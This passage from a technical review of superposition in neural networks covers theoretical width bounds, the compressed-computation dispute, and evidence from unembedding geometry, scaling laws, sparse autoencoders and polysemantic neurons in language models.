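The abstract of their paper gives the number of neurons as $m^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, $m^{2/3}$ is 100, which would mean about 5,000 ANDs per neuron. But the notation leaves out constants and any fixed power of $\log m$, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. Multiplying 100 neurons by the square of that logarithm gives 4,800, and multiplying by its fourth power gives 228,000. Multiplying by its fifth power gives 1.6 million, which is more than the obvious solution uses.

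The proofs contain large powers of $\log m$. In the simplest case, where each input feature has its own coordinate, the width is proportional to $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$. This grows more slowly than any power of $m$, but with natural logarithms and a constant of 1 it comes to about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, even with $\varepsilon = 1$, which makes the readings useless. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the construction needs fewer neurons than one per pair only above about 400,000 features. The width is so large because the proof makes each pair of features share about $\log^4 m$ neurons, or 2,300 when $m$ is 1,000, so that the chance of a bad reading anywhere is negligible. In the 5,000-neuron example, each pair shared 12.5 neurons and some bad readings were accepted. The theorems therefore describe how the required width grows with $m$, but they don't predict how many features a layer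 of 16,384 neurons can compute.

### Inputs in superposition

An MLP layer in a language model reads its inputs from the residual stream, where the features already overlap. Hänni and colleagues handle this by building the reading step into each neuron's input weights. For a neuron that would have read features 3, 17 and 40 directly, the weights are now the sum of the directions that read those features from the stream. The neuron therefore also picks up the interference in each reading. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions with two features present, one reading is off by about 0.02. The errors partly cancel when added, so a neuron that sums 50 such readings is off by about 0.16.

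The extra noise limits how many features a neuron can read and raises the width to $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithms. The abstract contradicts this theorem by giving $m^{2/3}$ for a single layer whose inputs are in superposition. In the body of the paper, the exponent 2/3 appears in the result for deep networks.

### Deep networks

Errors become a bigger problem when one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The next layer may be unable to compute with features even if the presence of each can be told from its absence. Hänni and colleagues give an example with two numbers between −1 and 1, where each feature is present if its number is positive. A straight line separates presence from absence for each feature, but no MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND linearly separable. Points just above and just below zero are arbitrarily close together, and a layer with finite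 weights can't map them to outputs a fixed distance apart. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, which guarantees that a layer can compute with it.

To keep the errors that small, their deep networks alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that only clean up errors. A cleaning layer assigns each feature to a random set of neurons, with a random sign for each neuron, and each neuron adds up the signed readings of its features. Without errors, each sum would be a whole number. A staircase-shaped combination of ReLUs, flat around each whole number from −2 to 2, rounds the sum to the nearest one, which removes any error smaller than 1/3. The method fails on a neuron when three or more of its features are present and their signs take the sum beyond 2, but this is rare enough that averaging over the other neurons makes up for it.

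With this correction, a network of width $d$ can emulate a circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ logic gates per layer on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs, using twice the circuit's depth. For a width of 4,096, this is 262,144 gates per layer, or 64 per dimension. Conversely, $m$ gates per layer require a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making all 499,500 ANDs from the earlier example available to the next layer would therefore require a width of about 6,300, before including $s^2$, constants and logarithmic factors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the argument for deep networks is a proof sketch and that some of its supporting material is still in draft.

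### How far the saving can go

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove a limit on any such scheme. Suppose one architecture can compute any list of $m'$ ANDs, given suitable parameters. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists, which is at least a constant times $m' \log m'$. If the network has a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, then $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features.

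The argument holds for any activation function, and it still holds if the network is wrong on some fraction of inputs below one half. It also holds when only two features are present at a time, so making features sparser doesn't avoid it. By contrast, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that can store features grows exponentially with $n$.

This is compatible with the result that all 499,500 ANDs, or any larger set of pairs, take only a power of $\log m$ neurons, because the two results count different things. In the simplest construction of Hänni and colleagues, the ANDs remain spread across the neurons, and each is read off with its own list of weights, which doesn't count toward the width. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to bring each AND to its assigned place in a compressed output that the next layer can use, so the network's weights must encode which AND goes where.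 For 499,500 ANDs, $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ is about 2,600.

Their own construction comes close to the limit, using about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both inputs to every neuron in that set. Each neuron in the channel for "social security" receives 1 from "social" and 1 from "security", and its bias subtracts 1. Later steps average over the channel and use thresholds to remove interference from channels that share some of its neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each input, and the neurons shared by two inputs compute their AND.

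Adler and Shavit found that the better choice depends on how many outputs an input affects. Output channels work well for an input that takes part in few ANDs but become too noisy for one that takes part in many. Their construction therefore splits the inputs by the number of ANDs they take part in, with the threshold at the fourth root of $m'$ (about 27 for 499,500 ANDs), and handles the groups separately. Its outputs are exact, so such networks can be stacked without correction layers.

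The basic construction assumes strict sparsity, with only two features present at once. Allowing $v$ features multiplies the number of neurons by about $v\,2^v \log m$. With ten features present, $v\,2^v$ alone is 10,240, which cancels the saving for any layer of realistic size. The lower bound is also limited, because it assumes the network must output the ANDs in a specified order. Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker bound for networks that may output them in any order.

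*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out how wide a stored vector must be for threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. When $k$ features are present and $k$ is small compared with any power of $m$, the required width is between $2k\log m$ and $16k\log m$, depending on how the units' biases are set and on which errors count. This theorem is about computing from features in bottleneck superposition. It doesn't address how many features can share a neuron, because each AND gets its own threshold unit, so 499,500 ANDs still take 499,500 units.

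### Does training find such solutions?

All of these constructions use hand-chosen weights, which training could fail to find, but a layer can compute ANDs without careful design. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random input weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND readable. To read the AND of $k$ and $l$, one adds the activations of the neurons that give both features weights of the same sign and subtracts the activations of those that give them opposite signs. If only $k$ is present, the sign of the weight for $l$ has no effect, so the two groups are equally active on average and cancel. If both are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. ReLU keeps the large positive sums and cuts off the large negative ones, so the same-sign group is more active.

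Random weights can make "$k$ and $l$" detectable from a layer's neurons, which gives training a starting point but makes linear classifiers weaker evidence of computation in superposition. A classifier trained on the neurons may detect "$k$ and $l$" only as a by-product of random weights that no later layer uses. Showing that a network computes in superposition therefore requires examining its weights or comparing its performance with what it could achieve without sharing neurons.

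*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability* reported output channels in the weights of small networks that had learned, through ordinary training, to compute ANDs of pairs of inputs. Adler and Shavit and the survey by Shi and colleagues both note this result. Researchers have disputed whether a network trained on a different task, computing a ReLU of each input, does so in superposition.

### The compressed-computation dispute

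In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network has 100 input features, each usually 0 and otherwise between −1 and 1. It embeds each feature along a fixed random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A single MLP layer of 50 neurons reads the stream and adds to it, and the output for each feature is the dot product of the resulting stream with that feature's vector. The target for feature $i$ is $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP layer's task appears to be computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

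Braun and colleagues used a naive solution as a baseline, which gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline, and its individual neurons contributed to the outputs of several features. They called the phenomenon "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than superposition should. Their experiments on this were inconclusive.

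Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, calculated the baseline error and traced the network's advantage to another source. Each present input is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6. Ignoring half of the features and computing the other half exactly halves this to 0.0833 per feature, after dividing by the probability that a feature is present.

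The advantage came from the stream itself. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions aren't exactly orthogonal, so what the residual connection delivers for feature $i$ is $x_i$ plus small amounts of the other features. If $E$ is the matrix whose columns are the 100 directions, the connection delivers $E^T E x$ where the target contains $x$. The MLP layer has to make up the difference, and its real target is

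$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^T E$$

The matrix $M$ mixes each feature's target with small multiples of the other inputs. Its diagonal is zero, and its other entries have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues could therefore replace the whole architecture with a plain one-layer MLP and set $M$ as they liked. The original $M$ reproduced the earlier results, and a random matrix with entries of a similar size had much the same effect. With $M = 0$, the network no longer beat the naive loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with a nonzero $M$ and continued its training on targets without mixing, it went straight back to the naive loss, so the mixing had done more than help training find a good solution.

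The loss also depended on the size of $M$'s entries. It fell as the typical entry grew from 0 to about 0.03, then rose again. The directions that the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly within the span of the 50 directions that $M$ stretches most. Weights derived from $M$ alone, by approximately factoring it into two matrices, one with no negative entries, also beat the naive loss but didn't match the trained network.

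The naive loss of 0.0833 is for targets without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't work out what an adjusted naive solution would achieve when $M$ isn't zero. This doesn't affect the comparison at $M = 0$, which is the one that counts against superposition. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars, and that it is still unclear how the network uses the mixing.

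Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, so that the target was exactly the ReLU of each input. Each of the 100 features was present with probability 0.02, so an input contained two on average. With the usual squared error, the 50 neurons learned 50 features almost perfectly and ignored the rest, as the previous result would predict. When they minimized the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Heimersheim was also an author of the two earlier papers.

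They measured how evenly the errors were spread by dividing the standard deviation of the squared error across features by its mean. A network that gets half of the features exactly right and is equally wrong on the other half scores 1. The network trained with squared error scored 0.999, and networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 scored between 0.028 and 0.046. A higher exponent penalizes a few large errors more relative to many small ones, which discourages the network from ignoring half of the features. For example, a single error of 1 adds about as much to the loss as two errors of 0.7 under squared error, but about twice as much under the fourth power.

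The paper reports that the naive solution had 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss, and a random network had 56 times. Adding a constant to the naive solution's outputs for the features it ignores, to allow for their average value, reduced its loss only to 26 times the trained network's. A fourth-power loss exaggerates the gap between the trained network and any solution that ignores features, so the trained network's weights are stronger evidence than these ratios.

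Each feature strongly activates a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The input weights are around 0.34 for neurons in the codeword and around −0.02 for the others. A positive input therefore activates the codeword and leaves the other neurons at 0, while a negative input turns the codeword off and activates the others only slightly. This is how the layer produces the shape of a ReLU. There are over two million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 50, and two random codewords of average length overlap by only about 0.6 neurons, so the set of active neurons distinguishes the 100 features.

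To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. In every pair they tried, with codewords of equal length, the largest output switched to the other feature. They also replaced all the trained weights with a three-parameter formula: a weight for neurons in the codeword, a weight for those outside it and an output scale. With the network's own codewords, the formula's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. With codewords they designed to overlap as little as possible, the lowest loss was 1.12 times the trained network's, so the particular codewords that training found don't seem to matter much.

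These codewords resemble the random sets of neurons in the construction of Hänni and colleagues, but the network is much less exact. When a feature is present, its output rises with a slope of about 0.81, compared with 1 for a true ReLU. Lower outputs reduce the false readings in the many absent features. Shi and colleagues point out that the theorems about binary ANDs don't carry over to this task, because it uses continuous values and a single layer with no correction step. In a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, with a score of 0.06, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether the network used codewords.

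The dispute is now over which conditions lead training to a solution in which 50 neurons compute 100 ReLU functions, rather than whether such a solution exists. The dependence on the loss may arise because this network's outputs are plain weighted sums of neuron activations, with no ReLU afterward to remove small false readings. The linear toy model of storage gained nothing from sparsity for the same reason. The absolute-value network had a ReLU on its outputs, and training with squared error was enough to make its neurons share features. A language model differs from both toy settings because its later layers do the filtering and its training loss is the error in predicting the next token.

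## What is the evidence for superposition in the residual stream?

We have no complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence that more than d_model of them have directions in the residual stream is indirect. The strongest evidence comes from counting what the stream has to carry. Researchers have also measured the angles between models' output vectors and extracted large dictionaries of directions from the stream, but inferring superposition from these results requires more assumptions.

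### Counting what the stream has to carry

The simplest counting argument is Nanda's, which compares a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The stream at each position starts as the embedding of one token, and later layers have to identify that token from those 768 numbers. If every token has its own direction, the stream has about 65 directions per dimension before any layer has run.

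Superposition isn't strictly necessary here, though. Sixteen binary digits can distinguish 65,536 tokens, so a model could number its tokens in binary and give each digit a direction, with all 16 directions at right angles. A neuron could still recognize a single token. If the model writes each digit as 1 or −1, the neuron can multiply each digit by its value in that token's number and add up the results. The sum is 16 for the right token and at most 14 for any other, so with a bias of −14 the neuron activates only for the right token.

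Whether this code involves superposition depends on what counts as a feature. It stores 16 digits without superposition, but it also stores 50,000 tokens along heavily overlapping directions, and neurons can pick out each token individually. The definition Shi and colleagues adopt would count the tokens as being in superposition, because it requires only that the directions overlap and that one decoder of a given type can read each feature to within a set error. Tokens are an unusually easy case, because only one occupies each position.

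It is better to count MLP neurons, because many of them can be active on the same token. Each MLP layer in the Pythia models has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so Pythia 70M, with 6 layers, has 24 neurons per dimension, and Pythia 6.9B, with 32 layers, has 128. These figures understate how much is written to the stream, because attention heads write to it too.

Suppose every neuron in Pythia 6.9B has exactly one meaning, so there is no neuron superposition. Each of the 524,288 neurons adds its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. If later layers read each neuron's feature separately, the stream is still in superposition.

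The argument fails if the neurons' outputs don't carry separate features that later layers read. Several neurons may contribute to the same feature, for example by each adding some evidence that the text is French along the same direction. If 128 neurons wrote to each direction, the whole model would need only 4,096 directions. A layer can also erase a feature that later layers don't need by adding its negative to the stream, so the stream doesn't have to hold every feature at once.

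These effects would have to be very widespread for the model to avoid superposition. Halfway through Pythia 6.9B, 262,144 neurons have written to the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions. Superposition follows if more than one in 64 of those neurons wrote a separate feature that some later layer still uses.

The stream also probably doesn't keep a separate feature for every neuron. If features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, only about 164 of equal strength can be active at once while the noise in each reading stays below 0.2. If all 262,144 neurons wrote separate features, only about one in 1,600 could be active on a typical token. The count therefore makes it likely that the stream holds more features than it has dimensions, but it doesn't show how many more.

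Gurnee and colleagues think that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has probably learned facts about more people than it has neurons, which is about 5 million. A first and last name take up at least two tokens, so they argue that a nonlinear step has to recognize the combination and add information about the person to the stream. They made this argument about neurons, but the stream has far fewer than 5 million dimensions, so the gap there is even larger. The argument works only if the model gives many people, or facts about them, directions of their own. It could instead describe each person by combining features such as profession, nationality and century, and a few hundred such features could distinguish a huge number of people.

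### When one kind of superposition implies the other

Neuron superposition usually implies bottleneck superposition because most MLP layers are wider than the residual stream. In Pythia 6.9B, each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a layer with neuron superposition that writes each of its features separately gives the stream more than four features per dimension.

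The implication fails when the stream is wider than the layer. The network in the compressed-computation dispute had 50 neurons and a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. If it had computed all 100 ReLU functions, as its designers first suspected, it would have had neuron superposition, but its stream would have had ten times as many dimensions as it needed.

It can also fail when the layer doesn't write its features separately. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The stream already encodes whether the text is code or a novel, so a later layer can combine that with a neuron's output to identify the feature. The neurons represent 200 features, but the stream needs only 100 directions for the neurons and two for the type of text. As with the binary code for tokens, one could also say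 that the 200 features share those 102 dimensions, because a later neuron can pick out each one.

A layer might also detect 100,000 phrases and use them only to identify which of 2,000 topics the text is about. If it writes just the topics to the stream, the phrases use none of the stream's capacity. A researcher who counts only these outputs would conclude that the layer computes 2,000 features and has no neuron superposition.

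Conversely, superposition in the residual stream doesn't imply that the neurons compute more features than there are neurons, as the earlier example of 16,384 phrases with one neuron each showed. The token embeddings alone may put the stream in superposition before the first MLP layer runs, so even a transformer with attention layers and no neurons could have bottleneck superposition.

### Angles between output vectors

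A model's last matrix, the unembedding, has one row of d_model weights for each vocabulary token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final state of the residual stream. Anyone with the weights can measure the angles between these rows.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured how much tokens' rows overlap in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1, squared the dot products between rows and averaged them. The average was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is d_model, so the rows overlapped less in wider models. The measurements were noisy, and they didn't fit a line to them. They also found that no token's row had shrunk to zero in any of the models, and concluded that these models represent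 all their tokens in superposition.

Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more rows than dimensions. For $n$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be smaller than

$$\frac{n - m}{m(n-1)}$$

With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00128. Random directions give almost the same value, 1/768, or 0.00130. An average of about $1/m$ therefore means the rows are spread out about as evenly as they can be. If they used only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the average would be at least about 0.01. But random directions are spread almost as evenly, so the result doesn't show that training arranged the rows carefully.

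Inferring superposition from this measurement also requires treating each token as a feature. Suppose the stream had 768 binary features at right angles to one another, and each token's row was a random pattern of them. The average squared overlap between rows would again be about 1/768, even though the features didn't overlap. The measurement therefore can't distinguish 50,000 token features in superposition from 768 features that combine to describe tokens.

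Row lengths are harder to interpret in a language model than in the toy model that Liu and colleagues used. In the toy model, a feature that the network has dropped has a vector of length zero, so if every vector has a nonzero length, the network represents every feature. In a language model, a row of zeros always gives its token a score of 0, which may be higher than the scores of many other tokens. The model can do better by giving a rare token a row that points away from the typical state of the stream, so that its score is usually negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why language models give every token a nonzero row.

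As Shi and colleagues note, these results concern only the model's output. They don't show how the middle layers store a feature such as "this text is Python code". In addition, unembedding rows are directions for reading the stream, which may differ from the directions that store features.

### Does the loss depend on width as superposition predicts?

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in how a model's loss depends on its width $m$. They trained toy models on 10,240 features and used weight decay, which shrinks or enlarges the weights during training, to control how much superposition developed. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law in the width only when feature frequencies also followed a power law. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/m$ for all three frequency distributions they tried, with fitted exponents between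 0.89 and 1.01.

They then measured the losses of the four families of language models on four text datasets, using about 20 million tokens from each. They fitted the losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + \text{constant}$$

with the same $C$ and $\alpha$ everywhere but a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that the toy model with strong superposition predicts. Doubling the width therefore reduces the first term by a factor of about 1.9.

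An exponent near 1 is weaker evidence for superposition than the angles are, because other mechanisms can produce it. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which the loss falls as $1/m$ because a wider network averages out noise in its parameters, though they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than the task requires. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so some of the improvement attributed to width may come from depth.

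Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the effects of width and depth by fitting the loss with one term proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, another proportional to one over the number of layers, and a third for incomplete training. They fixed the exponents and fitted only the coefficients. For Pythia, they described the evidence on width and depth as less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because the models cover a limited range of sizes. The fit worked better on reconstructed losses from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, after they excluded runs with too little training data. This supports the $1/m$ term specifically, but the fit doesn't test whether superposition causes it.

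A theory of when models drop features would give a more specific test. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy networks on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 present at a time on average. Narrow networks split the features into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors near zero. As the width increased, the second group shrank until every feature had a vector. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The width at which the second group disappears grows roughly as

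$$E \log \frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of features present and $n$ is the total number. For the earlier example of 100,000 features with 50 present, the formula gives about 380, before a constant factor of order 1. A stream of 4,096 dimensions is far above this, so the theory predicts that it would be worth representing all of the features with some interference. Making some features rarer than others raises the threshold, and the rarest features are the last to get vectors.

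The loss also fell slowly with width below the threshold and roughly as $1/m$ above it. Guo and colleagues cite work by Sarkar and Deka (2026) that found something similar when training small models to imitate a language model. When the small models were narrower than a critical width that follows the same formula, their loss couldn't fall below a certain level. Guo and colleagues suggest using SAEs to test more of their predictions in language models, but they didn't do so.

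### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give the most direct view of the middle of the stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic trained three SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the stream partly because it is narrower than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

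The researchers counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose sharply with dictionary size.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic didn't publish the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, but even if it had 100,000 dimensions, the largest dictionary would have more than 100 live latents per dimension.

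Many of the latents had clear interpretations. The one that responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to descriptions of the bridge in several other languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another latent responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and divisions by zero, but not to a misspelled word in English prose. The researchers chose four latents for their simple interpretations and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well each latent's description fit the text on which it was active. The description consistently fit the text where the latent was most active, but fit less well where it was weakly active. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent is active when the text fits its description.

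They also used steering to test whether these directions affect the rest of the model. Steering fixes a latent's activation at a chosen value while the model runs, which adds or removes some of its direction in the stream. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Fixing the code-error latent at three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the output that the corrected code would have produced. Raising a third latent, which responded to functions that perform addition, made the model answer 3 when it should have multiplied 1 by 2.

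Steering is stronger evidence than a good description, because it shows that later layers respond to the direction as the description predicts. But it doesn't show that the SAE has found exactly the direction the model uses. If a latent's direction has an overlap of 0.3 with the model's own feature, raising the latent to ten times its maximum still changes the feature by about three times the feature's maximum, assuming the two have similar scales. The published tests also cover far fewer latents than the thousands needed to show that there are more features than dimensions.

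The researchers checked whether the latents simply reproduced individual neurons from earlier layers, which would have made the SAE unnecessary. They took a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary and compared each one with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The latents also didn't match individual coordinates of the stream. Claude 3 Opus then wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for the latents on average. These comparisons suggest that the SAE isolates properties that no single neuron does, but they don't establish how many such properties there are.

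### What a count of latents can show

The number of live latents rose with the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, so it isn't a reliable count of features. A larger dictionary can reduce the reconstruction error even if the stream doesn't hold that many features, because there are more directions available to reconstruct each vector. The Anthropic researchers found that the best number of latents for a given computing budget kept growing with the budget over the range they tested, so their loss didn't identify a natural size.

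The count of dead latents isn't a reliable measure either. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number. Also, a latent for something that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens would usually count as dead even if it matched a real feature.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. Nanda gives the example of a feature for characters in hexadecimal numbers, which may split into 16 features, one for each character, in a larger model. The same can happen in a larger dictionary. The extra latents may describe real distinctions, but they don't necessarily correspond to separate features of the model. Besides the code-error latent, the researchers suspected that many other latents represent particular kinds of error, and it isn't obvious whether "division by zero" is a separate feature or a case of "error in code".

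The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to create latents for combinations of features. Suppose the stream stores "hexadecimal" and "the character 3" along two orthogonal directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents add 2 to the penalty. A single latent along the diagonal has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only about 1.41 for the same reconstruction. If this combination occurs often, the SAE can lower its loss by giving it a latent, even though the combination is not itself a feature in the stream.

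A dictionary could be very large without superposition if its latents represented combinations of features. For example, 10,000 features at right angles form about 50 million pairs, over four times the number of live latents in the largest of Anthropic's dictionaries. Latents for pairs would be recognizable from their geometry, because two pairs that share a feature would have an overlap of 0.5 and two pairs that don't would have no overlap. The Anthropic researchers found that latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings, but one would expect this both from pairs that share a feature and from overlapping features in superposition.

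Another objection is that a feature may take up more than one dimension. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced. An SAE builds vectors from single directions, so it might use seven latents, one for each day. Counting latents gives seven features in two dimensions, which looks like superposition, but there is none if the day is counted as one two-dimensional feature. As Shi and colleagues point out, methods of this type look for linear, one-dimensional features, so the size of the dictionary can't show whether the model's features have that form.

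High scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses, so counting high-scoring latents doesn't tell us how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Random directions are unlikely to match a model's features. Even among 34 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to any given feature typically has a cosine similarity with it of less than 0.1.

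The steering results are stronger evidence, since they show that at least some directions in the stream have specific effects on what the model does. The Anthropic researchers also reported a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary has to be to include a latent for it. This is consistent with the stream holding many rare features, but also with it storing rare concepts as combinations of common features.

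The objections to counting latents don't apply to the count based on neurons, because it doesn't use a dictionary. To avoid superposition, a model would have to build every token, phrase and name that later layers distinguish from at most d_model orthogonal directions. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 98% of the neurons in the first half of the layers would then have to reinforce features that other neurons also write, or write features that no later layer uses.

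## What is the evidence for superposition among MLP neurons?

The evidence for superposition among MLP neurons is weaker than for the residual stream. The large number of neurons in a model makes superposition likely in the residual stream even if every neuron has a single meaning, so it is not evidence that an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons. People often cite the many polysemantic neurons in language models, but a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

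### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer may have neurons to spare and still not line its features up with them. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2$$

and approximate each square with several ReLU neurons. A neuron that contributes to the first square is active when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large. A researcher who varied one input at a time would call it polysemantic, although the layer handles only two features and may have dozens of neurons.

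Training on next-token prediction can also favour neurons with several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four unrelated, equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The neuron then carries only the distinction between "A or B" and "C or D", so the model has one feature in one dimension.

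The researchers also found polysemantic neurons in larger networks trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that random initial weights can also make neurons polysemantic, even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

Other neurons only look polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a faceted one, which responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, though they admit that "shared meaning" is subjective. Some neurons in the Pythia models activate on punctuation that ends a sentence and raise the probability of most capitalized tokens. They also raise the probability of a few lowercase ones, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which follow a dot in web addresses. Both groups of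 tokens come after a full stop, so they are more closely related than they look.

### Composition can look like superposition

A feature that takes several neurons to detect doesn't prove superposition either. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two reasons why a representation may involve many neurons, using examples that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. In these examples, on/off neurons could represent the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes in several ways.

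| Code | Neurons | What one neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | One combination, such as green squares |
| Composition | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| Superposition | 4 | About half of the combinations, with nothing obvious in common |

Suppose a researcher looks for green squares in the second code, where all 16 combinations are equally common. The neuron for green is active on every green square, but only a quarter of the shapes that activate it are squares. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, is 0.4. Using the neuron for squares as well raises the score to 1. From these scores alone, the researcher might conclude that green squares are in superposition, even though each neuron has a single meaning and the code has as many neurons as features.

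The first code can mislead in the opposite direction. A classifier for the colour green works perfectly if it uses the four neurons for green shapes, and any one of them alone scores 0.4. But each of these neurons represents a particular green shape, and the code has no feature for green itself.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for a feature such as "is an athlete". A model might have a separate neuron for each kind of athlete. These neurons are recognizable because only one of them is active for any given person. A true combination of features is harder to rule out. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each have a clear meaning.

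Composition and superposition also trade off against each other. A set of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ patterns of activity. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the neurons need $2^n$ patterns to tell the combinations apart, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If only one feature occurs at a time, the neurons can represent up to $2^m$ features. Olah notes that real codes can mix the two strategies, because features that could combine in principle rarely do. Different phrases that end on the current token can't occur together, which made them a natural place for Gurnee and colleagues to look for neuron superposition.

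### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues argue that their evidence for superposition depends on two claims. The first is that there are more features than neurons. The second is that the neuron basis matters, meaning that training would give features their own neurons if there were enough. Without the second claim, a feature could involve several neurons simply because its direction is arbitrary relative to the neuron axes.

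"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used sparse probing to study seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations, and a $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. The probes covered over 100 features, including 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words.

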